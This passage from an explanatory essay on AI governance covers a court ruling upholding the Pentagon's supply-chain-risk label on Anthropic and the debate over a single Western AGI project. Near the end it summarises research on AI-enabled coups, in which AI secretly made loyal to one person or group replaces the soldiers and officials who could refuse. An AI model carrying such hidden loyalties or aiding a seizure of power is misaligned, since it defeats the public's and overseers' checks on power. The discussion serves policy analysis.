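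The government had by then dropped its claim that Anthropic could alter the military version of Claude after delivery. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority considered Anthropic's control over training and its theoretical ability to send updates enough to uphold the designation. National Law Review warns that the same reasoning could apply to any software company that can cut off a nonpaying customer. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought the majority's reasoning would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions officials disliked.

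For now, the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it in Defense Department work. The ruling doesn't ban Anthropic from the rest of the government, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). On 13 October, Anthropic asked all the judges of the Washington court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*).

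On 18 November, the administration opposed Anthropic's request for a rehearing, Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed panel rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018.

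The Pentagon has a reasonable argument that elected governments, not companies, should decide how the armed forces fight, and Amodei accepted that military decisions belong to the Pentagon. But the Pentagon could have acted on that argument by switching to another supplier, which Amodei had offered to help it do. The broader penalties could frighten other developers. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief by 17 former officials, who argue that no company can keep its safety promises if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get it blacklisted.

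Anthropic could afford to refuse because the agreement was worth less than 1% of its revenue. If the government had been paying for half its compute, refusing could have cost it about $3 billion a month. The more a developer depends on state money, the harder it is to keep a restriction that officials want removed. Some of Hegseth's threats didn't depend on funding, though, and a developer that took no public money could still face the Defense Production Act.

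### One national project

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that matches or exceeds people at all mental work. Congress would give the executive branch the money and authority to sign multi-year contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. The Defense Department would give AI supplies its highest priority rating, so manufacturers would have to fill those orders first. The Commission attached no safety conditions and gave few reasons for preferring this plan to others.

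Better arguments for a national project come from people who worry about security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that private laboratories can't protect their most important secrets from foreign spies, and that a technology this powerful should be under a government's chain of command. A single American project would also end the race between American companies. If it had a large lead over China, it could use some of that lead to work on safety, as in the race model.

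Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought, an organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, examined these arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They tentatively concluded that merging the companies would do more harm than good. They were unsure whether it would improve security, because a government could provide more protection but a single project would attract more determined spies. They were also unsure how it would affect racing. American companies would stop competing with each other, but China might see the project as a threat and speed up.

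Under the race formula, if four teams merge into two but enmity doubles from 0.5 to 1, the teams choose the same safety level as before and the chance of disaster stays at 50%. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang add in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals might respond with sabotage, because a government could hardly hide data centres of that size.

Hadshar and Davidson worried most about the concentration of power. When there are several developers, customers can turn to a competitor, and at least one developer may refuse an official's improper request. A single project would give its leaders sole control of the best AI. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Hadshar explain why this could be more dangerous than control of earlier technologies. Anyone who seizes power today needs the cooperation of soldiers, officials and engineers, who can refuse.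 AI that does their work would remove that obstacle, especially if its builders had secretly made it loyal to one person or group.

Supporters of a public project can reply that a few unelected company founders already have a great deal of power, and that a public project would at least answer to Congress, the courts and voters. Secrecy would weaken that protection, since Congress can't supervise work it isn't allowed to see. Most members of Congress knew nothing about the original Manhattan Project until the United States bombed Hiroshima.

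A national project might also be hard to stop. The Manhattan Project began because scientists feared that Germany would build the bomb first. By late 1944 the Allies had good evidence that Germany had no serious bomb programme, but the work continued. Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left for reasons of conscience. An AI project founded to beat China could also outlast its purpose. Congress could reduce this risk by writing the conditions for stopping into the law that funds the project and letting an independent body decide whether they have been met.
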